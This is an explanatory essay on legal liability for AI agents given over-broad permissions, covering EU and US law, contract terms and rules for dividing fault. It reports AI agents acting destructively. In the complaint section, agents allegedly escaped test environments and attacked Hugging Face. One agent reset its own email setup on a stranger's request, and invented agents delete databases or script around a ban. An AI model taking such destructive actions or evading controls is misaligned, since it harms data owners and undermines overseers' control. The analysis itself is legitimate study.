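Responsibility depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If they require approval of every refusal and the bank switches approvals off, the bank is in breach, but if they never mention the switch, the provider's own conduct is harder to justify. Providers therefore have an incentive to write very cautious instructions, including some that few customers could follow while getting useful work done. Regulators should look at how customers use the system before deciding that an ignored instruction settles who is responsible.

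Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

Two authorities might examine the same failure. Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model inside them. This authority also covers deployers within the group, while national authorities supervise other deployers. If OpenAI misused its own high-risk product in Europe, the AI Office could examine it as both developer and deployer. If a bank misused the product, a national authority would examine the bank and the AI Office would examine OpenAI, and each authority might hold records the other needed.

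### Whether a permission change makes the deployer a provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose, and the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale).

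A permission change could meet these tests, though usually not because of the added access alone.

| Change the bank makes | Probable result under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| Lets its coding agent delete databases | The bank stays a deployer, because the use is not high-risk before or after |
| Gives the coding agent access to loan applications and has it decide who gets credit | The bank becomes a provider, because the new purpose is high-risk |
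| Turns off approvals in a credit-scoring system, using a switch the provider assessed | The bank stays a deployer, but may be breaking the instructions |
| Removes the approvals in a way the provider never assessed | The bank probably becomes a provider, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements |

In the loan example, the change of purpose makes the bank a provider, and the new permission only makes that purpose possible. The case would be harder if nobody at the bank had decided to automate lending. An engineer might give the agent access to loan applications to fix a formatting error, and a loan officer might later start asking it which applicants to refuse. A regulator could reasonably say that the bank had changed the system's purpose by letting this continue, but it would be hard to establish when the bank became a provider.

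How the law treats the removal of approvals is also uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. It would help if the guidelines treated the choices in an ordinary settings menu as planned by the provider only when the provider had assessed them together. Two settings that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination, as Patriot's standby and automatic settings were.

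Once the bank becomes the provider, the original developer is no longer the provider of that system but must still cooperate. Since July 2026, the developer has been expressly required to give the bank technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The bank could not easily obtain these on its own.

The developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most developers of general coding agents have good reason to include this term. A bank that ignored it and used the agent to automate lending would have a provider's duties, but much less of the information needed to perform them. This result is harsh, but it gives the bank a strong reason to read the terms first.

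### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

People who suffer harm can seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, including when customers use it over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

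A coding agent may have several updates a month, which makes the cut-off date harder to apply. An agent first sold in 2025 falls under the old rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new release on the date the developer makes it. A minor correction in January 2027 would probably not change which rules apply, but a new model that behaves quite differently might.

The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn after release, among other things.

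Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user of an AI agent might similarly approve a dangerous command without reading it properly. A developer that has published figures on how often this happens would find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. Warnings don't fully protect the developer either, because a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

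The directive is much narrower on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work even part of the time. The bank could not claim for its reports database, because it is a company and the data is used for work. Alexey Grigorev is a natural person, but his course data would probably be excluded too. He also recovered it, and under the directive deleted data does not automatically count as a loss if the owner can restore it at no cost.

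The directive would better protect the customers of a photo-storage company whose maintenance agent deleted their family pictures. Suppose the company had given the agent permission to delete anything, and the agent mistook a customer's folder for a temporary copy. The customer could claim against the agent's developer if the agent was defective. The company's mistake about permissions would not reduce the developer's liability to the customer, though the developer could try to recover part of the compensation from the company under national law. The customer might also have a claim against the company, whose own storage software would count as a product.

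If the customer had been running the agent at home and had told it not to ask again before deleting files, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the customer's own fault. Telling the agent not to ask is evidence that the customer was careless, but if many users do the same, it is also evidence that the developer should have expected it.

Claimants should now find it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act's oversight rules could therefore help an injured person's claim, even though the Act offers no compensation.

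### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A deployer that only sets permissions usually falls outside the Product Liability Directive, unless it substantially modifies a product and then puts it into use or passes it on. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for carelessness involving AI. For instance, if a claimant showed that a deployer had failed to follow the instructions for a high-risk system, a court could have presumed, subject to some conditions, that this failure caused the system's harmful output.

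The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless deployers therefore depend on the law of each member state. A claimant in one country may have to prove causation where a court in another would infer it from the same facts. That proof may depend on the workings of a model that neither the claimant nor the deployer can examine.

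### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, a person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

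Suppose the bank could create a separate cloud account that can read databases but not delete them, at a cost of $3,000 a year in staff time. Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that the agent wrongly deletes a database, which would cost $4 million. The expected loss is $8,000 a year, so if the account would prevent nearly all of it, the bank was careless not to create one. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and juries are usually told only that people must act as a reasonable person would, but the formula shows which facts matter.

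Developers' precautions are also judged by comparing their cost with the expected loss they prevent. Suppose a better deletion check would cost a developer $2 million a year and reduce the expected loss of each of 10,000 customers by $400 a year, for a total of $4 million. The developer can therefore have a duty to make the improvement even though no single customer could justify paying for it.

It may be that nobody knows how likely an AI system is to cause harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but perhaps not the limits. The paper, written with funding from Microsoft, is about regulation in Britain and the EU, but the same split in knowledge makes an American negligence case harder to prove. The paper also cites the legal scholar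 Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

That argument is stronger for a wrong medical prediction than for an over-broad permission like the one in the Kiro case, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

Purely financial losses are harder to recover. In most states, someone who has suffered no injury or property damage usually cannot recover lost money by suing for negligence, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as property. A bank customer who missed a house purchase because the reports database was gone might have a contract claim against the bank but no claim against the agent's developer.

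### Defective products and the law of agency

American product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, in design and in warnings. A default setting that lets an agent delete live databases without asking for confirmation could be a design defect. In many states, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available. There often would be one, since the same product may already offer a stricter mode.

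American law is less settled than European law on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over the design of a chatbot app used by a boy who killed himself, but not over the ideas the app expressed. In 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit alleges negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that product liability developed around physical goods, while an AI system's output varies with every interaction. Product-liability law may fit permissions better than conversation, because a default setting is the same for every customer and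 a court can compare it with alternatives.

The law of agency determines when one party is liable for another's acts. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness in the course of their work, so a person harmed by the engineer's bad configuration can usually sue the bank. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary of court decisions, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The bank's automatic liability for its employees' carelessness therefore doesn't extend to everything the program does. Someone harmed by the program normally has to show that a person or company was careless or that a product was defective.

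However, the company that sells a system can be an agent. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software screened him out of jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated. On that theory, a deployer that gives an AI system wide authority may increase the developer's legal risk as well as its own.

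### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, from 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers developers, most deployers and end users.

The law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The bank could not argue that the agent decided by itself to delete the database, but it could argue that its engineer had no way of foreseeing the deletion because the developer's documentation described the command as harmless. Both arguments might involve the same logs, so judges will have to decide whether a defendant is making a forbidden claim about autonomy or a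 permitted one about foreseeability.

AB 316 is still useful because it keeps disputes focused on what people did. It would not affect Amazon's explanation of "user error, not AI", which blames a person. It also does little to resolve disputes between companies, because each can still blame the other. California addresses part of that problem separately. For economic losses such as medical bills, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of several parties at fault, who must then divide it among themselves. For pain and suffering, each party pays only its own share.

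### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, the rule against unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

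Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, left out or removed safeguards while testing them, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of those incidents.

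OpenAI denies having hidden its problems. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what happened, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

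Pusateri's point about other laboratories could help either side. If every competitor has the same difficulty, OpenAI may have met its industry's ordinary standard. But a widely known difficulty is also foreseeable, and an industry's usual practice can be careless.

No customer could share the blame in this case, because OpenAI built the models, set the test conditions and gave the agents their task. A court can order the company to produce evidence about its monitoring, which METR's mandate did not cover. If the case goes that far, it may clarify what a developer must do when it widens its own agents' powers for a test.

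We may learn less about compensation from the lawsuit. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its losses. It is unclear how AB 316 would apply, because that law refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the people of California.

Public nuisance law gives states a flexible but uncertain tool. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. The California precedent is more favourable to Bonta, and it is why his complaint puts so much weight on what the company knew. He must still persuade a court that a company's testing can threaten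 a right shared by the whole public.

### Federal proposals

Bills in Congress would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Under that wording, a bank that only chose a broad setting offered by the developer would probably still be treated as a deployer.

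Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model and its limits, and would lose the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. Lummis reasonably argues that a doctor who knows those limits should be responsible for applying professional judgment. The argument is weaker for an autonomous agent, because the professional may not see a decision until the agent has carried it out.

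Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump asked officials to recommend legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Whether such a statute would override AB 316 would depend on the statute's wording, since AB 316 regulates a defence in court rather than how companies build AI.

### How contracts move the loss

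Between a developer and a deployer, the contract often matters more than any of these laws. For example, Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement makes the customer responsible for activity under its account. Under either clause, the developer could argue that the deployer was responsible for an overly broad permission.

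Both companies also cap their liability, with some exceptions, at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's exclusion also lists lost data. If the bank had paid $250,000 in that period and the deletion cost it $4 million, it would bear at least $3.75 million even if it proved the developer was entirely at fault. It might recover nothing if a court treated the whole loss as excluded.

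A liability cap has a fair purpose, because a developer that charges a small monthly fee cannot insure every database its customers own, while the bank knows what its data is worth and can pay for backups. But the cap weakens the developer's incentive to fix a fault that costs its customers far more than it costs the developer. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit. California law prevents a company from capping its liability for deliberate harm, but this does little for a customer whose supplier was merely careless.

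An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Both developers promise to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, which would not help with a deleted database. In return, customers promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, such as claims caused by use that breaks the developer's rules. The bank could therefore have to pay for a lawsuit against the developer.

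A contract between a developer and a deployer does not bind a person who never agreed to it. Suppose a hospital gives an agent too much access, the agent deletes a patient's allergy record, and a doctor then prescribes a drug that injures the patient. The patient did not sign the hospital's contract with the developer, so the liability cap in that contract does not limit the patient's claim. The Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids a manufacturer from using any contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. If the patient wins against the developer, an indemnity may let the developer recover the money from the hospital, but the developer bears the loss if the hospital cannot pay.

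Melcher, Culp and Harned, lawyers who advise technology companies, warn in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that the owner of a website an agent visits may hold the agent's developer directly liable for unauthorised access, as Amazon is trying to do in its lawsuit against Perplexity. In their view, the division of liability among developers, platforms and users "remains unresolved", and future disputes may depend partly on the steps a developer documented. A deployer should also document how it chose an agent's permissions, because that evidence will help if a contract makes it responsible for them.

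### Who is within reach when a permission was too wide

| Regime | Developer | Deployer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | For poor oversight design or instructions | For ignoring instructions, weak oversight or missing logs; for a provider's duties if it becomes one | Not as an employee or in private use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | If the default or design made the product defective and a person suffered a covered loss | Usually only if it makes or substantially modifies the product | Not liable, but the user's own fault can reduce their compensation |
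| US negligence | If it failed to take reasonable care over a default, a check or a warning | Often the most direct target, and liable for careless employees | Possible, though a claimant will usually prefer to sue the employer |
| US product defect | If the court treats the software as a product | Rarely, unless it also sells the product | No |
| California's AB 316 | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
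| California's claims against OpenAI | The state's target, on allegations still unproven | OpenAI also held this role | OpenAI's own staff gave the agents their task, but the named defendants are the organisations |
| Developers' commercial terms | Pays up to the cap, with exceptions | Bears most of the remaining loss and may owe an indemnity | An employee is not normally a party |

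## Rules for dividing responsibility, tested on one incident

Statutes and contracts determine whom an injured person can sue, but they often leave judges, insurers and lawyers to decide how to divide the fault. At least three rules are plausible. A command rule would hold whoever issued the permissions responsible for the result. A cheapest-preventer rule would hold responsible whichever party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. A layer rule would hold each party responsible for the controls it set.

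An invented case can test these rules. A company runs online bookings for 400 restaurants. An engineer there asks a coding agent to speed up a slow search page, and the agent deletes the customer database and starts building a new one. Restoring the backup takes three days, during which the restaurants lose $1 million in bookings. The restaurants did nothing wrong, so the whole loss has to be divided among the agent's developer, the company and the engineer.

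### Whoever issued the permissions answers

The command rule borrows from command responsibility, the doctrine under which courts convict commanders for war crimes that their troops committed. The rule's main advantage is that an outsider has to identify only one party. The restaurants don't know who wrote which setting, but they know that the booking company deployed the agent. The rule also stops the company from escaping blame by leaving the settings to a junior employee.

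The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* lists the duties that come with a commander's authority, which include making sure that troops know the law, preventing breaches, and punishing or reporting the people who commit them. But the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, points out that command responsibility is not strict liability, so a commander is not guilty just because a subordinate committed a crime.

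Prosecutors must prove that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* add causation, meaning the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Effective control is the practical ability to prevent or punish. The booking company has much of this control because it can stop the agent, narrow its access or get rid of it, but it cannot change the model's tendency to make drastic repairs. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, judges held that the law cannot oblige a superior "to perform the impossible", as the Case Matrix Network records. Appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, in 2018, partly because the trial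 judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. A company that cannot inspect the model it uses could make a similar argument.

Most deployers would not know enough to be held responsible, although courts have used several standards for what a commander must know. Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a military commander can be guilty if he "should have known" about the crimes in the circumstances. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), the appeals judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, applied a stricter standard. They rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and required that the commander actually had information available to him that put him on notice of crimes, which meant more than knowing about some low risk.

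The treaty is also more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, as quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. Managers at a booking company are civilians. A manager who had ignored a test report showing that the agent was about to delete live databases would meet all of these standards. One who had only read about deletions at other firms might meet the "should have known" standard, but probably not the others.

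Command responsibility's duty to prevent harm transfers easily to a deployer, but its duty to punish does not. The company can discipline its engineer and withdraw the agent's access, but withdrawing access only protects other databases and has no deterrent effect. The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, which an agent cannot do. It is therefore more useful for deciding who must explain the harm than who must pay for it. It is fair to make the company explain a permission it issued even if it had no reason to expect the deletion, but it should not have to pay unless someone shows at least that it should have known.

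### Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply pays

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the cost of accidents most cheaply. Several parties may fail Learned Hand's test of carelessness, but under Calabresi's approach a single party bears the loss, even if it was not careless. Because that party will pay, it has good reason to work out which precautions are worth taking, and the others need not duplicate them.

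Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, reach a similar principle while studying who should decide whether an agent may use a customer's account on a website, the issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an agent to do what the account holder could already do. The account holder can revoke this authority, and the agent cannot exceed it. Zhang and Xu would protect an agent from exclusion by the website if the agent met certified standards, such as those for security and logging.

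Zhang and Xu would put responsibility on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs. Account holders would answer if they knowingly overrode required warnings. But Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a single liability rule. They also treat the account holder as one person, whereas at the booking company an engineer might override a warning on the employer's account.

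The victim may be the one who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose each of the 400 restaurants could save a copy of its bookings automatically for $2 a year. The total of $800 may well be less than the company would have to spend, so a strict version of the rule would leave the restaurants with the loss. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI incidents, warns against concluding that victims have a duty to take a precaution just because they could have taken it. It gives developers the main responsibility for prevention in most cases because they are usually best placed to restrain the agent. It presents this as a duty to prevent future harm and leaves blame and legal liability aside.

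### Each party answers for the layer it controlled

Under the layer rule, the developer is responsible for the model's training, the defaults and the software that enforces permissions. The booking company is responsible for managed settings and account access, and the engineer for personal settings and requests. Nobody is held responsible for someone else's choice, and everyone still has a reason to be careful.

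The difficulty is working out how much each choice mattered. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows showing who influenced what. A court would then use three kinds of evidence to mark each arrow heavy, moderate or light. The goals that people built into the system help show intent, its warnings and predictions help show what was foreseeable, and its safeguards help show whether the developer took reasonable care.

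In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent starts other agents that copy protected material. If the user made an innocent request, the user's arrow is light and the developer's is heavy. If the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows are heavy. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the weights are a matter of judgment and don't convert into percentages. The evidence may also be limited, because an automated check like the original version of Claude Code's auto mode leaves no reasoning behind for most of the actions it allows.

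Real incidents can be harder to sort into layers than that example. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to tools and messaging services. A researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it.

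Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When Natalie kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, asked her twice to confirm, and then reset it. Chris had to reinstall the mail software, but the email with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Asking for confirmation did not help because Natalie had no authority over Chris's agent.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, with the agent, with Chris for setting no access controls, with the framework's developers for giving the agent unrestricted access to commands, or with the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and add that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently. It is also unclear who granted the unrestricted access. The paper attributes it to the framework's developers when listing who might be at fault, but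 its description of the set-up includes it among the researchers' own choices. If the researchers chose it, much of the blame moves from the developer's layer to the deployer's.

Shapira and colleagues want builders and deployers to state, at a minimum, what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures it will miss. Such a statement would have helped here, because anyone writing one for Ash would probably have noticed that Ash took orders from strangers.

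### The booking company's database, in four versions

The four versions of the booking company's case differ in which safeguard failed.

- **Unsafe default.** The product let agents delete databases without asking unless the customer changed a setting, and the company had not changed it.
- **Approvals off.** The product asked before deletions by default, but the company's administrators turned the prompts off for everyone.
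- **Policy ignored.** The company's written policy required approvals. The engineer switched them off anyway, and nothing in the software prevented it.
- **Ban ignored.** Administrators banned deletions in the managed settings, followed the developer's instructions and tested the ban. The agent got around it with a script that, according to the documentation, the software would block.

Suppose that without any check, an agent at a company like this one has a 1 in 200 chance each year of wrongly deleting the database. The expected loss is

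1/200 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 a year.

Suppose also that people refuse half the wrongful deletions they see in approval prompts. The prompts then save $2,500 a year and cost $1,000 in engineers' time. The ban stops nine in ten wrongful deletions, which leaves an expected loss of $500. All these figures, and the yearly costs per customer in the next table, are invented.

| Version | Developer's precaution | Company's precaution | Engineer's precaution | Loss avoided |
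|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default | Ask by default: $1,150 | Find and change the default: $2,200 | None assumed | $2,500 |
| Approvals off | Remove the off switch: $4,000 | Leave prompts on: $1,000 | None assumed | $2,500 |
| Policy ignored | Remove the off switch: $4,000 | Lock the setting: $1,400 | Follow the policy: $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Ban ignored | Close the gap: $250 | Remove the agent's deletion rights: $6,000 | None assumed | $500 |

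Each precaution that restores the prompts costs at least the $1,000 of engineers' time. Removing the off switch is expensive because many customers use it safely on isolated test machines. Removing the agent's deletion rights is expensive because this company's engineers often need the agent to replace old databases. Even with no other check in place, removing those rights would cost more than the $5,000 it saved. If $10 million were at stake, removing them would save $50,000, and the company would be careless not to do it.

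Under Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the loss it would avoid, the developer and the company were both careless in the version with the unsafe default. Only the company was careless when it turned approvals off, and both the company and the engineer were careless when the engineer ignored the policy. When the agent got around the ban, only the developer was careless.

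The formula does not measure how serious each failure was, so dividing the loss takes another step. Suppose an investigator finds that the developer knew its model tended to choose drastic repairs and did too little about it, and counts this as 10 per cent of the fault in every version. Together with the failures above, this might give the following division.

| Version | Command rule | Cheapest-preventer rule | Layer rule |
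|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default | Company, if it should have known about the default | Developer | Developer 75% ($750,000), company 25% ($250,000) |
| Approvals off | Company | Company | Developer 10% ($100,000), company 90% ($900,000) |
| Policy ignored | Company, if it should have known that engineers did this | Engineer | Developer 10% ($100,000), company 40% ($400,000), engineer 50% ($500,000) |
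| Ban ignored | Nobody | Developer | Developer 100% ($1,000,000) |

The command column uses the "should have known" standard. Under the stricter Blaškić standard, even the company that turned off approvals might not be held responsible, because it knew of only a small risk.

The company's responsibility is clearest when it turned the approvals off itself. If the unsafe setting was the default, the command rule is harder to apply, because the developer wrote the permission but the company adopted it by installing the product, and it is hard to say which of them issued it. The cheapest-preventer rule works better here, since one change by the developer would protect every customer. But a company that expected to pay nothing would have little reason to read its own settings, which is a good argument for the layer rule's 25 per cent.

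When the engineer ignored the policy, the cheapest-preventer rule makes the engineer liable for $1 million, which an engineer could not pay. People already risk losing their jobs if they are careless, so the threat of that liability would not make them much more careful. Under the layer rule, the engineer's share is still $500,000, but an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the restaurants could collect $900,000 from the company. The company could have locked the setting for $1,400 a year, so it has little reason to object.

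The most serious problem for the command rule is the case in which the agent got around a ban. The company did what a careful commander would do, and the developer had no command over the agent at the time. The rule therefore holds no one responsible to the restaurants, although the developer could have closed the gap for $250 per customer.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against shifting blame to the provider in this way. It compares the provider to someone throwing a ball, who cannot make anybody catch it, and predicts that pushing responsibility "upstream" will end in frustration and conflict. The company did choose to rely on the agent, but a person catching a ball can see it coming. The company had no practical way to see a gap that, according to the documentation, did not exist.

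The results also depend on how often people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent. At that rate, approval prompts would save the booking company $680 a year, less than the $1,000 they cost, so the company could reasonably say that turning them off was not careless. An automated check that caught 89 per cent, as Anthropic's did in the same test, would save $4,450. Investigators would then want to know whether the developer had offered such a check and whether the company had used it.

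### The responsibility gap

In every case so far, at least one party was careless. If the ban had instead failed because of a flaw that no reasonable amount of testing would have found, the layer rule would assign every party zero per cent of the fault, even though the restaurants would still have lost $1 million.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But if a machine keeps learning, its maker may be "in principle not capable of predicting" its behaviour (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for behaviour they could neither predict nor control.

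Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a robot commits an atrocity, he argued, its programmers may have warned of the risk, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the robot. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility. He also thought a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

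The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there is a responsibility gap. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, or no one is, as with some accidents. They think the real danger is a "control gap", where a machine's behaviour is riskier than people should accept. Peter Königs argues that even if responsibility gaps existed, their consequences would be less worrying than critics assume.

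Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can close a responsibility gap by volunteering to answer for the harm, even after it has happened. He rejects the stronger idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for anything an autonomous weapon does. By the same reasoning, Amazon's warning could commit Kiro's users to explaining what happened but could not make them blameworthy.

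Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are more convincing than Matthias on most permission failures. Matthias's argument depends on unpredictable behaviour, but a deployer can know that a broad permission is dangerous without predicting a particular deletion. Reed and colleagues consider holding people responsible simply because they chose AI to carry out an activity, but point out that the law also looks at foreseeable risks and precautions. They still think regulators can hold companies accountable for autonomous systems.

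But when nobody could have found a rare flaw, it seems more honest to admit that nobody was to blame. The restaurants need compensation more than they need someone to blame. If such a flaw destroys a database worth $1 million once in 100,000 years of use, the expected loss is $10 per customer each year. The developer could add that to its prices and use it to buy insurance. It would then pay for the loss even though it had done nothing wrong, much as a manufacturer can under strict product liability.

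People can also close one kind of responsibility gap before any harm occurs. *Deviant Machines* takes the idea of "active responsibility", the duty to prevent future harm, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, and presents a gap in this duty as the only kind that better design can close. A developer and a customer close part of that gap when they agree on who tests the ban after each update.

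### How mock jurors reassign the AI's blame

Jurors do not always divide responsibility the way philosophers or economists would. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how ordinary people divide fault when an AI system is involved. Each of the 199 participants, Americans recruited online who had at least a bachelor's degree, judged two of four invented accidents.

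One accident closely resembles the booking company's. An electronics shop owner shares a server with a restaurant owner. The shop owner does not label or back up his data, although the server's provider has twice advised him to. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the server's password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI system finds the server full and deletes older data without asking, which costs the shop owner $100,000.

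Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided it again. In the last stage, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money.

Of the 190 people whose answers passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. In the data-loss case, the system received some of the fault in 37 per cent of the answers. One participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anybody.

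When participants could no longer blame the AI system, they often did not shift all of its share to the company behind it. Three participants' answers show how this affects the victim. All three first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The last column applies if both the company and the user can pay.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim recovers from a $100,000 loss |
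|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Scaled everyone's share up evenly | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

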